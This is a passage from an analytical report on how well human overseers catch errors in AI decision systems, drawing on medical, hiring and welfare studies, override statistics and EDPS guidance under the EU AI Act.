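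The project's full report, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025), adds that overseers often go along with a biased AI when its bias matches their organisation's norms and goals. At a benefits office that wants to cut spending, a clerk might confirm a wrong refusal but double-check a wrong approval. The Joint Research Centre's short account, *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (EU Policy Lab, 2025), warns that human oversight may even perpetuate discrimination.

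However, the experiment was artificial. The job consisted of adding up numbers, and recruiters do not normally hire people based on six characteristics in a table. Some participants questioned the choice of characteristics. A bad decision cost them a few euros at most, and nobody lost a real job or loan. The fieldwork dates from 2023, and the software was a simple statistical model that could not discuss its advice. On the other hand, the professionals received an explicit warning that many real overseers never get, which should have made the bias easier to correct.

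### Doctors who follow wrong advice

In medical experiments, each case has a right answer, so researchers can count mistakes directly. *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram*, from the Radiological Society of North America, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists each read 50 mammograms and assigned every image to one of the standard categories that help doctors decide what to do next. An AI system appeared to suggest a category each time, but the researchers had prepared the suggestions themselves. They made the first ten correct, so that the radiologists would find the system credible, and 12 of the next 40 wrong.

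*Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, gives the results by experience.

| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists got more than half of the cases wrong when the suggestion was wrong. The 30% error rate was artificially high, so a real product would probably do less total harm. But radiologists might not notice its errors more easily, because they would have more reason to trust a system that is wrong only once a week. The review also raises the concern that fluent, confident language from newer AI models could make automation bias more likely, though its studies did not test this directly.

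A team in Beijing used a working AI system and got a much better result. Forty clinicians from 20 hospitals looked for ruptures of a knee ligament in MRI scans of 200 cases. They read every scan once with AI and once without, in random order and two weeks apart. With AI, their average accuracy rose from 87.2% to 96.4%, and their time per scan fell from 14 seconds to 9.

Across 8,000 readings, the AI led clinicians to correct a wrong diagnosis 833 times and to abandon a right one for a wrong one 132 times. Those 132 cases made up almost half of the 290 mistakes that clinicians made with AI, partly because the AI had helped them correct most of their other mistakes. The AI was wrong in about 9% of the readings, and clinicians reached the right diagnosis in roughly two thirds of those readings.

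Unlike the radiologists, the clinicians had seen examples of the AI's errors beforehand, and the screen showed the AI's confidence level for each diagnosis. The team had also told them not to rely on it completely. The team interviewed 20 of them afterwards, and all denied that the AI had misled them. If clinicians cannot tell when an AI has misled them, an office can learn little by asking its clerks whether they rely too much on the software.

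Other recent experiments mostly resemble the mammography study. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined brain scans, some of which the AI had wrongly marked as showing an aneurysm. Inexperienced readers rated 63% of those scans as unremarkable without AI, but only 23% with it. Very experienced readers rated the same share as unremarkable with and without AI. Each percentage comes from only 30 readings, so the difference between the groups could be partly due to chance.

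RSNA also reported an experiment that gave physicians explanations with the AI's advice. When the advice was wrong, their accuracy was about 24% with explanations of the individual image and 26% with more general ones. When the advice was right, their accuracy was 93% and 85%, respectively. Explanations of the individual image led physicians to trust the AI more quickly, whether or not its advice was right. An explanation can therefore make bad advice more persuasive, which matters because Article 14 of the AI Act relies on overseers being able to interpret a system's output.

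People also make this kind of mistake on tasks they could easily do alone. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, Vicente and Matute (2026) asked participants to decide whether tissue samples showed a fictitious disease by comparing the amounts of dark and light cells. The AI was systematically wrong about some samples. Warnings about possible errors made people less likely to adopt the AI's bias. Even so, in the last of three experiments, participants with AI support made more errors than those without it.

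In earlier research by the same psychologists, people kept making a biased AI's errors after they had stopped using it. This complicates a method from the Dutch guidance, in which a reviewer decides some files before seeing the recommendation. A clerk who has used faulty software for a year may agree with it even when deciding alone, because the clerk has learned its errors.

### What a person adds to the AI

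Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, pooled 1,955 results from 420 papers in which people worked with generative AI, which produces text or images. People with AI did better than people alone by about half a standard deviation, a medium-sized effect. But in the 171 results that included a measurement of the AI alone, people with AI did about a third of a standard deviation worse than people alone or AI alone, whichever did better. The same researchers had found this pattern in 2024 with mostly older kinds of AI.

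The comparison with AI alone is more useful for oversight because an office that has already bought the software wants to know what the clerk adds. In experiments where the AI was better than the person, adding the person made results worse on average. Results varied widely, though, and many of the experiments involved creating something rather than checking a decision. AI agents also found the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage.

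Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy*, think such experiments make people look worse than they are. In the 74 studies behind the 2024 analysis, which they re-examined, people and AI together did better than either alone when the person was better than the AI, but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. The typical study was a single session of about 30 tasks, with no practice and no feedback on which answers were correct. Only ten studies gave such feedback, and people and AI together tended to do better in them.

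Berger and colleagues call this evidence tentative, and none of the 74 studies compared the same task with and without feedback. Their argument is plausible for jobs in which people find out about their mistakes. A radiologist, for example, may learn from a later biopsy that a scan showed cancer. But a benefits clerk who wrongly refuses a claim usually hears nothing more unless the applicant appeals, so even after ten years in the job, the clerk may have learned little about the software's weaknesses.

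### Recruiters on a Danish job portal

Human review sometimes looks more effective in studies of real work than in laboratory experiments. Kaya and Bogers (2026), in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, analysed 58,765 vacancies handled by recruiters at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, between April 2023 and July 2025. For each vacancy, the software recommended 100 candidates. Recruiters could check this list before searching the CV database, or skip it and search by themselves.

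Kaya and Bogers divided the rate at which recruiters contacted women by the rate for men. A ratio of 1 means parity, and a lower ratio means women are underrepresented.

| Who selected the candidates | Average ratio |
|---|---|
| AI alone, if Jobindex had contacted its top recommendations automatically | 0.70 |
| Recruiters who skipped the AI's list | 0.81 |
| Recruiters who checked the AI's list and then searched | 0.85 |

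The recruiters made the AI's selection more balanced. The ratio was 0.79 among candidates they contacted from its list and 0.88 among those they found in their own searches afterwards. The group they contacted was also more balanced than the group they had merely viewed or clicked on, which suggests that closer attention to individual candidates helped.

The recruiters decided when to check the list, partly based on the vacancy's industry and how difficult it seemed, so some of the difference between 0.81 and 0.85 may come from the vacancies and not from the AI. Jobindex also hid candidates' names, photos and gender, so the recruiters may have corrected the imbalance without intending to. Jobindex does not know who got the jobs, so nobody can tell whether the recruiters found better candidates. However, vacancies with more balanced lists did not receive fewer positive replies.

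The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment had to choose between two applicants on a screen that already showed the software's recommendation, whereas the Danish recruiters viewed more than 100 CVs for a typical vacancy and could look for people the software had missed. A benefits clerk who can only click "confirm" or "reject" is in a situation closer to that of the professionals in the experiment.

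### Why studies find both automation bias and algorithm aversion

The hiring and lending professionals ignored advice that would have earned them money, while the radiologists accepted wrong advice. Part of the difference comes from what the researchers counted. Gaudeul and colleagues measured how often people followed advice of any quality, while the mammography researchers concentrated on cases where the advice was wrong. The first method is good for detecting algorithm aversion and the second for detecting automation bias. The same person can show both by rejecting a lot of good advice and accepting a lot of bad advice.

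How much people rely on a system also depends on the circumstances. The radiologists first saw ten correct suggestions in a row, whereas the professionals saw no proof that their software worked. People who interview applicants for a living may also trust their own judgement of character, while someone unsure about a shadow on a scan has more reason to want a second opinion.

Another explanation is *selective adherence*, the tendency to follow advice when it fits what one already believes. In experiments in the Netherlands, participants saw a prediction of a teacher's performance that contradicted other evidence. They did not defer to an algorithm more than to a human expert, so the researchers found no automation bias. But participants followed a prediction of poor performance more readily if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority, whether the prediction came from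 the algorithm or the expert. This pattern did not appear when the researchers repeated the test with Dutch civil servants, shortly after a national scandal over discrimination in childcare benefits. The scandal may have made officials more careful.

With selective adherence, the same clerk could show both biases. Suppose a clerk believes that self-employed people hide their income, and a plumber and a hairdresser, both self-employed, file claims. The clerk might confirm, without opening the file, the software's wrong recommendation to refuse the plumber's claim, and then reject its correct recommendation to grant the hairdresser's. Neither mistake would be visible in an average across all files.

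This explanation works best where reviewers have opinions about the people they assess, as in benefits, hiring or policing. It works less well for the radiologists, who presumably did not prefer one category of mammogram to another. The Joint Research Centre experiment does not clearly confirm it either, since people's preferences had as much influence without advice as with it.

### What officials did in practice

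Outside the laboratory, officials have rarely changed the output of the systems they review.

| System | What it assesses | How often officials changed the result |
|---|---|---|
| Poland's profiling of the unemployed | Which category of support a job seeker belongs in | Less than 1% of cases |
| RisCanvi, in Catalonia's prisons | The risk that a prisoner will reoffend, among other things | About 3% |
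| VioGén, used by Spanish police | The risk of further violence against a woman who has reported a partner or ex-partner | About 5% |

The Polish figure comes from the digital rights foundation Panoptykon, the Catalan one from Spanish press reports, and the one for VioGén from the auditing organisation Eticas. The working conditions that the EDPS described help explain the Polish rate. In VioGén, officers could raise a woman's risk level but not lower it, so they could get her more protection if they noticed that the software had underestimated her risk, but they could not correct an overestimate.

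In the Dutch childcare benefits affair, human checks failed where they might have prevented serious harm. From 2013, the tax authority used a self-learning model to select benefit applications for closer examination. One of the factors was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. An official then reviewed the applications with high risk scores but, according to Amnesty International's report *Xenophobic machines* (2021), received no information on why the model had given those scores. The authority wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters and demanded large repayments, and the government resigned over the affair in January 2021.

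The official could examine the application but not why it had been flagged, so a missing signature or receipt could seem to confirm the score. The model was only one cause of the affair. Harsh legislation and the authority's treatment of parents also did great damage. Better review of the scores would have helped some families but would not have changed the rule that small errors could lead to full repayment.

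The EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights examined more recent practice in a report on high-risk AI that drew on 38 interviews (FRA, 2025). The agency stressed that such systems can profoundly affect people's rights when authorities use them to decide who receives benefits or asylum. Interviews can show how organisations think about these risks and which safeguards they rely on, but finding out how many wrong outputs their overseers catch would require examining the decisions themselves.

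### Why a low override rate proves little

The Polish, Catalan and Spanish officials may not have been doing their job, but the figures alone cannot prove it. Three imaginary offices show why. Each office processes 1,000 claims, and its clerks override 30 recommendations.

| Office | Wrong recommendations | What the clerks overrode | Wrong decisions after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Northtown | 30 | All 30 wrong ones | 0 |
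| Midtown | 200 | 30 of the wrong ones | 170 |
| Southtown | 30 | 30 correct ones | 60 |

Northtown, Midtown and Southtown all have an override rate of 3%, but Northtown's clerks make no mistakes, Midtown's miss most of the system's errors, and Southtown's double the number of errors. A higher rate wouldn't show how well clerks catch errors either. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's study rejected advice very often, but this did not make their decisions fairer or earn them more money.

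Interpreting an override rate requires knowing how often the software was wrong and whether the clerks overrode the right cases. For risk predictions, this is difficult even in principle. If police protect a woman because VioGén rates her risk as high, and nothing happens to her, the prediction may have been wrong or the protection may have worked. Housing claims are easier to assess because an experienced colleague can recheck a sample of the files and establish what the decision should have been.

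An extremely low override rate can still be a reason to investigate. Polish advisers changed fewer than one in a hundred of the software's results, although it sorted people with very different lives into only three categories. The software would have to be remarkably accurate to need so few corrections. Since there is also evidence that managers discouraged overrides, many wrong results probably went through.

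### Should a less accurate person review a more accurate system?

If software makes fewer mistakes than clerks, letting clerks overrule it could make decisions worse. Suppose the software gets 50 out of 1,000 claims wrong, and clerks override 100 of its recommendations. If 30 of these overrides correct an error and 70 replace a correct recommendation with a wrong decision, the office ends up with 90 mistakes instead of 50. The review also delays every claim and adds to the office's costs.

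If a claim can only be granted or refused, review reduces mistakes when more than half of the clerk's overrides of the software are correct. A clerk who would be less accurate than the software when deciding every claim alone can still meet this condition, provided the clerk mostly overrides the software when it is wrong.

Something similar happened in the Beijing experiment. Fifteen of the clinicians had no special training in sports medicine. Alone, they diagnosed 79% of the scans correctly, while the AI got about 91% right. With the AI, they reached 95.5%. Less accurate people can therefore improve a more accurate system, but the findings of Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that they usually do not, so an office should not assume that its clerks will improve its system.

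Someone also has to decide whether the organisation may lawfully and fairly act on a prediction, even an accurate one. In the Joint Research Centre experiment, the generic software made better predictions than the fair software, at least on the available data, because it also used gender and nationality. An employer who followed it faithfully might have hired slightly better workers while discriminating against women.

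Defenders of human review often argue that dignity requires a person to consider the case of anyone about to lose something important, even if this does not make the decision more accurate. Many people share this intuition, and it fits Fink's suggestion that overseers are better at giving people a hearing than at checking an algorithm's output. However, it justifies only a review in which somebody pays attention to the applicant. A clerk who confirms her refusal in ten seconds has not treated her with more dignity than the software did. An applicant, particularly one whose rent is due, might also reasonably prefer a correct automated decision to a wrong one by a sympathetic clerk.

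A more practical argument for human oversight is that people need to be able to contest decisions. If an applicant objects that the income used in a calculation is not hers, software can repeat the calculation, but somebody has to consider her objection and have the power to change the result. This is a good reason to have people available after a decision, but a weaker reason to have them check every decision beforehand, because most applicants may have nothing to contest. Reviewing only contested decisions also does little for applicants who never object.

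For checks before a decision, the best reply to this objection is that a reviewer may have information about an unusual case that the software lacks. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, a study of radiologists, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023) point out that full automation may not be the best choice when people have such information. Software that is right about 98 claims out of 100 may have no data showing that an income record belongs to someone else with the applicant's name, but a clerk can find this out by phoning the applicant. If the clerk has only the software's records and is worse at interpreting them, the objection stands, and the office would do better to have the clerk phone applicants instead.

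## What makes human oversight effective?

A clerk improves the office's decisions only by correcting more of the software's outputs than he or she makes worse. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) worked out what a person needs in order to do this reliably. They treated reducing risk as the main aim of oversight and argued that an overseer is effective if and only if four conditions hold.

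### The four conditions

| Condition | What the overseer needs | How the benefits clerk can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Causal power | The ability to change what the system does or what follows from it | The clerk rejects a refusal, but a manager reinstates it |
| Epistemic access | Enough knowledge of the situation, the risk and the possible remedies | The screen does not show whose income record the software used |
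| Self-control | The ability to choose an action and carry it through | After 150 similar files, the clerk's mind wanders and the clerk clicks "confirm" |
| Fitting intentions | The will to reduce the risk, with due regard for other interests | The clerk notices the wrong record but confirms the refusal to meet a savings target |

All four conditions have to hold at once, so even a motivated clerk cannot review a decision properly if the screen hides the income records. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2016 to 2019, is an example of the condition on intentions failing. It compared tax records with the incomes that welfare recipients had reported, and sent out debt notices when the two differed. According to the EDPS, staff could in theory have understood and overridden the results, but many processed the notices without proper review because management's targets rewarded volume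 over accuracy.

According to Sterz and colleagues, causal power, epistemic access and self-control also make someone morally responsible for an outcome. A clerk who could not have known about the namesake, or could not have stopped the refusal, therefore does not deserve the blame for it. Overseers seem to see their own position similarly. In *Don't blame me* (2026), an experiment involving a drone crash, participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and less causally connected to the crash than those who had one.

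Sterz and colleagues sorted the influences on the four conditions into technical design, individual factors and the working environment. In technical design, a stop button gives the clerk causal power, and a readable display improves epistemic access. Among individual factors, exhaustion weakens self-control, while good training can help with every condition. In the working environment, time pressure can reduce epistemic access and even causal power, for example if the clerk has only a moment to reject an output before the letter goes out.

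Accountability can strengthen or weaken oversight. A clerk who expects to explain decisions may check them more carefully. But if the office requires a written report for every override and none for a confirmation, the clerk may confirm a doubtful refusal to avoid the report. Conflicting roles can also weaken oversight. Sterz and colleagues describe a manager who has to select the best job candidates and also prevent unfair selection, and who may neglect fairness when the two duties conflict.

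The weakness of this account is its vague central terms. An overseer needs "sufficient" knowledge, and if a clerk misses an error after a careful check, one can always conclude that the clerk knew too little. Sterz and colleagues defend the vagueness because different jobs require different levels of knowledge and power. The conditions are therefore useful for finding out why oversight failed, but an office also needs a way to count how often it fails.

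### Hits, false alarms and the threshold for acting

Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, proposed using signal detection theory, a standard psychological model of decisions based on uncertain evidence. The "signal" is an error by the system. When the clerk overrides a wrong output, that is a *hit*. Letting it through is a *miss*, and overriding a correct output is a *false alarm*.

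The model separates two qualities that a simple accuracy figure combines. *Sensitivity* is how well the clerk can tell wrong outputs from correct ones. *Response bias* is the threshold of evidence the clerk requires before reporting an error. At the same sensitivity, a clerk with a lower threshold catches more errors but also overturns more correct outputs.

Suppose the software produces 1,000 outputs, of which 50 are wrong. The clerk catches 60% of the errors, so 20 remain. The total number of errors after review also depends on how many of the 950 correct outputs the clerk overturns.

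| False alarm rate | Errors missed | Correct outputs overturned | Wrong decisions after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| 10% | 20 | 95 | 115 |
| 3.2% | 20 | 30 | 50 |
| 2% | 20 | 19 | 39 |

A clerk who catches most of the errors can therefore still more than double the number of wrong decisions. At a false alarm rate of about 3.2%, the clerk would introduce 30 errors, as many as the clerk corrects. In general, review helps only if the false alarm rate is below the hit rate multiplied by the number of wrong outputs and divided by the number of correct ones. This limit falls as the software becomes more accurate. If only 10 outputs in 1,000 were wrong, a clerk who caught 60% of them would add more errors than they corrected if they overturned more than about 0.6% of the correct outputs.

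The obvious remedy is to tell the clerk with the 10% rate to be more cautious. That would achieve surprisingly little. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), which applies the theory to tests of how well people check AI-assisted work, gives the usual formula for sensitivity:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations. The clerk with 10% false alarms has a d′ of about 1.5, and the one with 2% has about 2.3. If the less sensitive clerk raised the threshold until false alarms fell to 2%, the hit rate would drop to about 30%, leaving 54 wrong decisions. Even at the best threshold, this clerk would leave about 47 wrong decisions, only three fewer than the software alone. To get down to 39, the office has to improve what the clerk can see or understand. These figures assume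 that the evidence for correct and wrong outputs follows two bell curves of equal width, which may not be true of real files.

The table also gives every mistake equal weight. Suppose all 1,000 outputs are recommended refusals, so that a miss leaves an eligible applicant without money and a false alarm means paying someone who is not eligible. If the office considers a wrongful refusal five times as harmful as a wrongful payment, the software alone causes 250 units of harm. The clerk with 10% false alarms reduces this to 195, despite making more mistakes. The right threshold therefore depends on how harmful the office considers each kind of mistake, and the office should make that judgement openly instead of leaving it to each clerk.

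People may not adjust on their own for which kind of error does more harm. In two of their experiments, Vicente and Matute found no evidence that the type of error an AI made affected how readily people followed it or how well a warning worked. Their participants were not medical experts and may not have considered a missed disease worse than a false diagnosis. The EDPS suggests that training should, where appropriate, cover which kind of error overseers should watch for more closely.

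Langer and colleagues extend the model to unfair outputs, which requires choosing a standard of fairness. If the software refuses single parents more often than couples, a clerk might call this unfair because the refusal rates differ, or accept it because the software is equally accurate for both groups. Without an agreed standard, nobody can say whether an override was a hit or a false alarm.

An office that finds low sensitivity still has to identify the cause. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, divide monitoring into having the information, noticing it and interpreting it correctly. In the case of the namesake, the date of birth might be missing from the screen, or it might be in small type below forty other fields. Or the clerk might see that the dates differ and assume a typing error. The supplier can fix the display, but only training or experience will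 teach the clerk that a different date of birth probably means a different person.

### Authority and time

The EDPS has turned its 2025 report into a list of practical measures, the *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* of May 2026. EU institutions can use it to assess their own arrangements, but it is not a formal test of compliance. The evidence for the measures is uneven.

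The EDPS wants overseers to be able to pause or halt the whole system if they suspect a systemic fault, without risk of reprisal. Being able to halt the system gives overseers causal power, and protection from reprisal makes it easier for them to keep fitting intentions. The case for this comes mainly from failures. In 2020, an algorithm used by England's exam regulator gave about 40% of students lower grades than their teachers had predicted. According to the EDPS, an external advisory group had no power to change the algorithm. Such cases show that advice without authority may achieve nothing, but not how many errors a stop button prevents.

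Workload limits mainly serve self-control and epistemic access. The EDPS recommends a maximum quota for each shift, no other tasks during oversight work, and breaks after emotionally demanding or high-stakes decisions. Psychological research supports such limits. *Psychometric curves reveal changes in bias, lapse rate, and guess rate* (2023) explains that people who watch for rare signals typically detect fewer of them as time passes. Aviation research cited by the EDPS also suggests that time pressure makes people more likely to accept a computer's solution without looking for contrary information.

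None of this shows whether a benefits clerk can handle 40 files a day or 80. The office could find out by having a colleague recheck a sample of files from the beginning and end of each shift. It should also keep the quota as a maximum, because if managers come to expect 40 files from a good clerk, the limit becomes the kind of target that undermined reviews in Robodebt.

### Confidence scores and explanations

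A confidence score supports epistemic access by telling the clerk how certain the software is about an output. Its value depends on calibration and sensitivity, which *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) distinguishes. Scores are well calibrated if they match how often the software is right, so that, for example, 95% of the outputs scored at 95% are correct. They are sensitive if correct outputs get higher scores than wrong ones.

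Software that is right on 95% of claims could display "95%" on every file and be perfectly calibrated, but the clerk would not learn which files to check. Scores of 99% for most claims and 60% for those with duplicate names would be more useful. A supplier can often correct poor calibration afterwards, but improving sensitivity typically requires changing the model or its training. Even a sensitive score would not help if the software were very confident about the namesake's income.

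Sterz and colleagues note that research on confidence scores has had inconsistent results. The Beijing experiment cannot show whether the scores help on their own, because the clinicians received examples of the AI's errors and a warning along with its confidence levels.

A related method has worked better on certain tasks. The software offers a set of answers that contains the correct one with a chosen probability. If the set has one answer, the software decides alone, and otherwise a person chooses from the set. Sterz and colleagues cite research in which restricting people to these answers made joint decisions more accurate. When the office can only grant or refuse a claim, this means sending uncertain files to the clerk.

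The EDPS also wants overseers to receive the reasoning behind each output in plain language, but the evidence on whether explanations help is mixed. The EDPS cites one study in which explanations reduced overreliance when the tasks were difficult and the explanations simple, and others in which explanations increased it. In a 2021 experiment with 220 clinicians choosing antidepressants, wrong recommendations did particular damage when they came with limited but easily understood explanations. It would be safer to show the clerk the income record itself, with the name and date of birth, than a fluent sentence about why the income is too high.

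### A second reviewer

For decisions with legal effects or a high impact on people, the EDPS wants more than one person to carry out oversight independently. A second person may know something the first does not, which improves epistemic access, and can also resist a colleague's bad intentions. The two can work one after the other, or in parallel without seeing each other's answers. The EDPS says parallel review keeps one person's opinion from influencing the other's.

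The result depends heavily on what the office does when the clerks disagree. Suppose two clerks each catch 60% of errors and overturn 10% of correct outputs, and their mistakes are unrelated.

| Rule for overriding the software | Errors missed | Correct outputs overturned | Wrong decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| One clerk decides | 20 | 95 | 115 |
| Either clerk can override | 8 | about 180 | about 188 |
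| Both clerks must agree to override | 32 | about 10 | about 42 |

Two clerks who would each do harm alone improve on the software's decisions when both must agree to override it. Letting either clerk override the software makes the decisions worse. If the office instead sent every disagreement between the clerks to a manager, as the EDPS suggests for disputes they cannot resolve, the manager would receive about 195 files, only 24 of which contained a software error.

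In practice, the clerks' mistakes will often be related. If neither screen shows the date of birth, both clerks will miss the namesake. Each may also rely on the other to be careful. When Gaube and colleagues used their framework to describe a hiring process with two designated overseers, they found a risk that neither would take full responsibility. This was an exercise on paper, so they did not measure the risk. An office can reduce it by hiding each clerk's answer from the other and recording both.

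### Staying alert and keeping skills

The EDPS recommends rotating overseers between tasks so that they do not get too used to any one. Rotation is meant to support self-control, and it is a reasonable idea because attention is well documented to decline during monitoring. But that evidence does not show whether rotation restores attention or how often people should rotate. Frequent moves could also reduce epistemic access, since a clerk who has spent a year on housing claims may recognise the software's trouble with duplicate names that a newcomer would miss.

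Another EDPS measure is to test overseers periodically without the software. This could protect the skills they need for epistemic access, since a clerk who never calculates an entitlement may forget how. Like the Dutch guidance, the EDPS suggests that overseers could record their own answer before seeing the system's, at least when a decision is not urgent.

Making a judgment before seeing the AI's advice did not cure automation bias in a trial by Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), reported in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*. Forty-eight physicians, over a third of them final-year medical students, classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. An AI gave advice on each one. The researchers told the physicians that the AI had been 96% accurate in earlier tests, then made it steadily worse. It classified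 90% of the sounds correctly in the first block of ten, 60% in the second, 50% in the third and none in the last.

Half of the physicians saw the AI's answer before classifying each sound. The others gave their own answer first and could then revise it. Across both groups, accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. Answering first did not improve overall accuracy. In the last block, the physicians who had answered first got 52% right, compared with 65% for the others, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted.

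The physicians who judged first stayed about as accurate in their initial answers throughout, so they had not become worse at listening to hearts. But their confidence in those answers fell faster than their trust in the AI, and they sometimes gave up a correct answer for the AI's wrong one. Only six of the 48 mentioned afterwards that the AI had become less reliable, and 18 did when the researchers asked directly about changes. Reviewers who don't notice that a system is failing can make little use of their authority to halt it.

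The trial does not rule out that judging first could work elsewhere. The AI deteriorated unusually fast, and in the last block the researchers deliberately mismatched the sounds and their visual display. They did not test whether regular practice without AI preserves skills over months, which Schlicker and colleagues consider possible. But an office should not assume that clerks will defend their own answers just because they wrote them down.

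Planted errors address the problem of attention more directly. Airport security systems sometimes insert fictitious weapons into X-ray images at unpredictable moments, and the screener immediately learns whether he or she spotted them. The EDPS values this technique, called Threat Image Projection, because it keeps screeners alert and gives them feedback. It therefore supports both self-control and epistemic access. The EDPS gives no detection rates for it, but cites research on industrial process control in which experiencing system failures during training reduced automation bias.

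A benefits office could add to a clerk's files an invented claim that lists the income of someone with the same name as the applicant, provided that no real applicant suffers if the clerk misses the error. It could use the same files to test compliance. However, a clerk who expects planted errors may start rejecting anything unusual. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* notes that a test which counts only the errors caught rewards suspicion, and recommends including true but surprising statements alongside the errors. The office should likewise include some unusual claims that the software has handled correctly, and count how many the clerk overturns.

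### Feedback from the people affected

Applicants often know things that neither the software nor the clerk can see. The EDPS recommends accessible ways to appeal and wants organisations to use people's reports when retraining or updating a system. In its 2025 report, the EDPS also proposes surveys and anonymous reporting, and advises organisations to tell people what changed as a result. These measures mainly serve epistemic access, though hearing from someone who nearly lost a home could also strengthen a clerk's intentions.

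Direct evidence that such channels make overseers more accurate is lacking. The best support is indirect and comes from studies that Berger and colleagues re-examined, in which people working with AI tended to do better if they learned which answers were correct. To gain that benefit, the office has to send the outcome of an appeal to the clerk who confirmed the refusal as well as to the supplier's engineers.

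Appeals also reveal mostly wrongful refusals, because an applicant who wrongly receives money will rarely complain. A clerk who hears only about wrongful refusals might override refusals more readily, which could be right if they do more harm than wrongful payments. But the office would also need to recheck some granted claims to find out how many more wrongful payments resulted.

### Designing the screen and the job

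*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) examines what oversight is like for the people who do it. Its workshops involved four groups of three people from psychology and computer science. Participants had 20 minutes to check an AI's grades for 82 student answers, less than 15 seconds each. They often tried to check everything, but found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to look for the AI's typical weaknesses or concentrate on borderline grades.

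The participants wanted to understand their role and how the AI reached its decisions, to contribute something meaningful, and to exchange views with colleagues and the AI. Faas and colleagues combined these wishes with an existing model of good work into twelve design considerations. The model holds that work should be stimulating and tolerable, give people autonomy and a sense of mastery, and connect them with others. The workshops explored what people want from an oversight screen but did not test whether the resulting designs would help them find more errors.

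In *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, a longer study set in people's everyday work, Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026) followed eight university tutors for three months. The tutors oversaw an AI learning assistant that chatted with 159 statistics students, and each had to give feedback on at least five conversations a week. The tutors found the work mostly autonomous and tolerable, but repetitive, and they felt cut off from the students and from each other.

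The researchers then changed the interface in six ways. A filter for choosing conversations made the work more stimulating, and a feature for sharing cases with other tutors created a sense of community that they valued. The tutors still doubted that their feedback mattered, and they had some reason to, since the university used it to update the assistant only once during the study. Faas and colleagues concluded that a better interface cannot solve this problem if overseers never see what their interventions achieve. The study involved eight tutors and did not measure how many errors they caught, so it is better evidence about motivation than about accuracy.

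Interface design can affect accuracy too. *Humans supervising Artificial intelligence* describes two online experiments in which participants checked information that an AI had extracted. Both the information they received beforehand and how the screen presented the task significantly affected how well they detected errors. A supplier should therefore test different screens with real clerks before choosing one, and count false alarms as well as errors caught.

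A filter that highlights uncertain files would spare the benefits clerk a lot of dull work, but it would also draw attention away from errors the software makes with high confidence, so the clerk should review some randomly chosen files as well. The office also has to decide what the clerk's review is for before it designs the screen. In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI*, an article for general readers, distinguishes detecting errors from making a system more transparent and ensuring that people can contest its decisions. A clerk who mainly hears objections needs a telephone and the power to reopen a claim more than confidence scores.

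### Systems that need too much rescuing

The EDPS warns that a system that needs frequent human intervention to work correctly or avoid harm should not go into production until its makers have dealt with the risks. This is the document's most important point, because poor software can make oversight look successful.

The clerk who catches 60% of errors and overturns 10% of correct outputs makes things worse when the software gets 50 claims in 1,000 wrong. If the software gets 200 wrong, the same clerk corrects 120 errors and adds 80 new ones, reducing the total to 160. The office could truthfully report that human oversight had prevented 40 wrong decisions, but claimants would still face more than three times as many mistakes as with the better software and no clerk.

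IBM's Watson for Oncology, a system that recommended cancer treatments, shows how human oversight can fail. According to the EDPS, it sometimes suggested unsafe or unsuitable treatments, and IBM relied on oncologists to catch them. Many of those doctors lacked the time, the tools or enough understanding of the system to challenge it with confidence.

The EDPS does not define "frequent", and the number of overrides alone would be a poor guide, because the reason for each one also matters. Gaube and colleagues count a person taking over at the limits of a system's competence as a legitimate form of oversight. The benefits software may pass every file with a duplicate name to a clerk, fifty times a day, and still be working as planned. But if clerks keep finding new kinds of wrong refusal that the supplier did not foresee, the office should stop using the software until the supplier has fixed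 it.

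## How can anyone tell whether oversight works?

From December 2027, before putting benefits software on the market, a supplier will have to show that people can oversee it effectively. For most uses in Annex III, the supplier will do the checking itself, and the European standard that would specify what to check is still a draft. Giving clerks files with known errors and counting how many they catch would provide the most informative evidence, but Article 14 does not require such a test.

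### The supplier checks its own software

Before selling a high-risk system, a provider must put it through a conformity assessment. The law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Article 43*, an online copy of the 2024 text, requires "internal control" for systems under points 2 to 8 of Annex III, which include recruitment, credit scoring and benefits. This procedure does not involve a notified body, which is an independent organisation that a member state has authorised to assess products. Providers of biometric systems can choose between internal control and assessment by a notified body, but the 2024 text required a notified body if no harmonised standards existed. The Digital Omnibus has since amended the article, but the European Commission's online version, *Article 43*, does not yet show the changes.

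Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control* reproduces the three steps of internal control. The supplier verifies that its quality management system complies with the Act, checks its technical documentation against the legal requirements, and verifies that its design and development process matches the documentation. None of these steps involves watching a clerk use the software. A careful supplier would test the software with clerks and put the results in the file, but others might document only that it has an override button.

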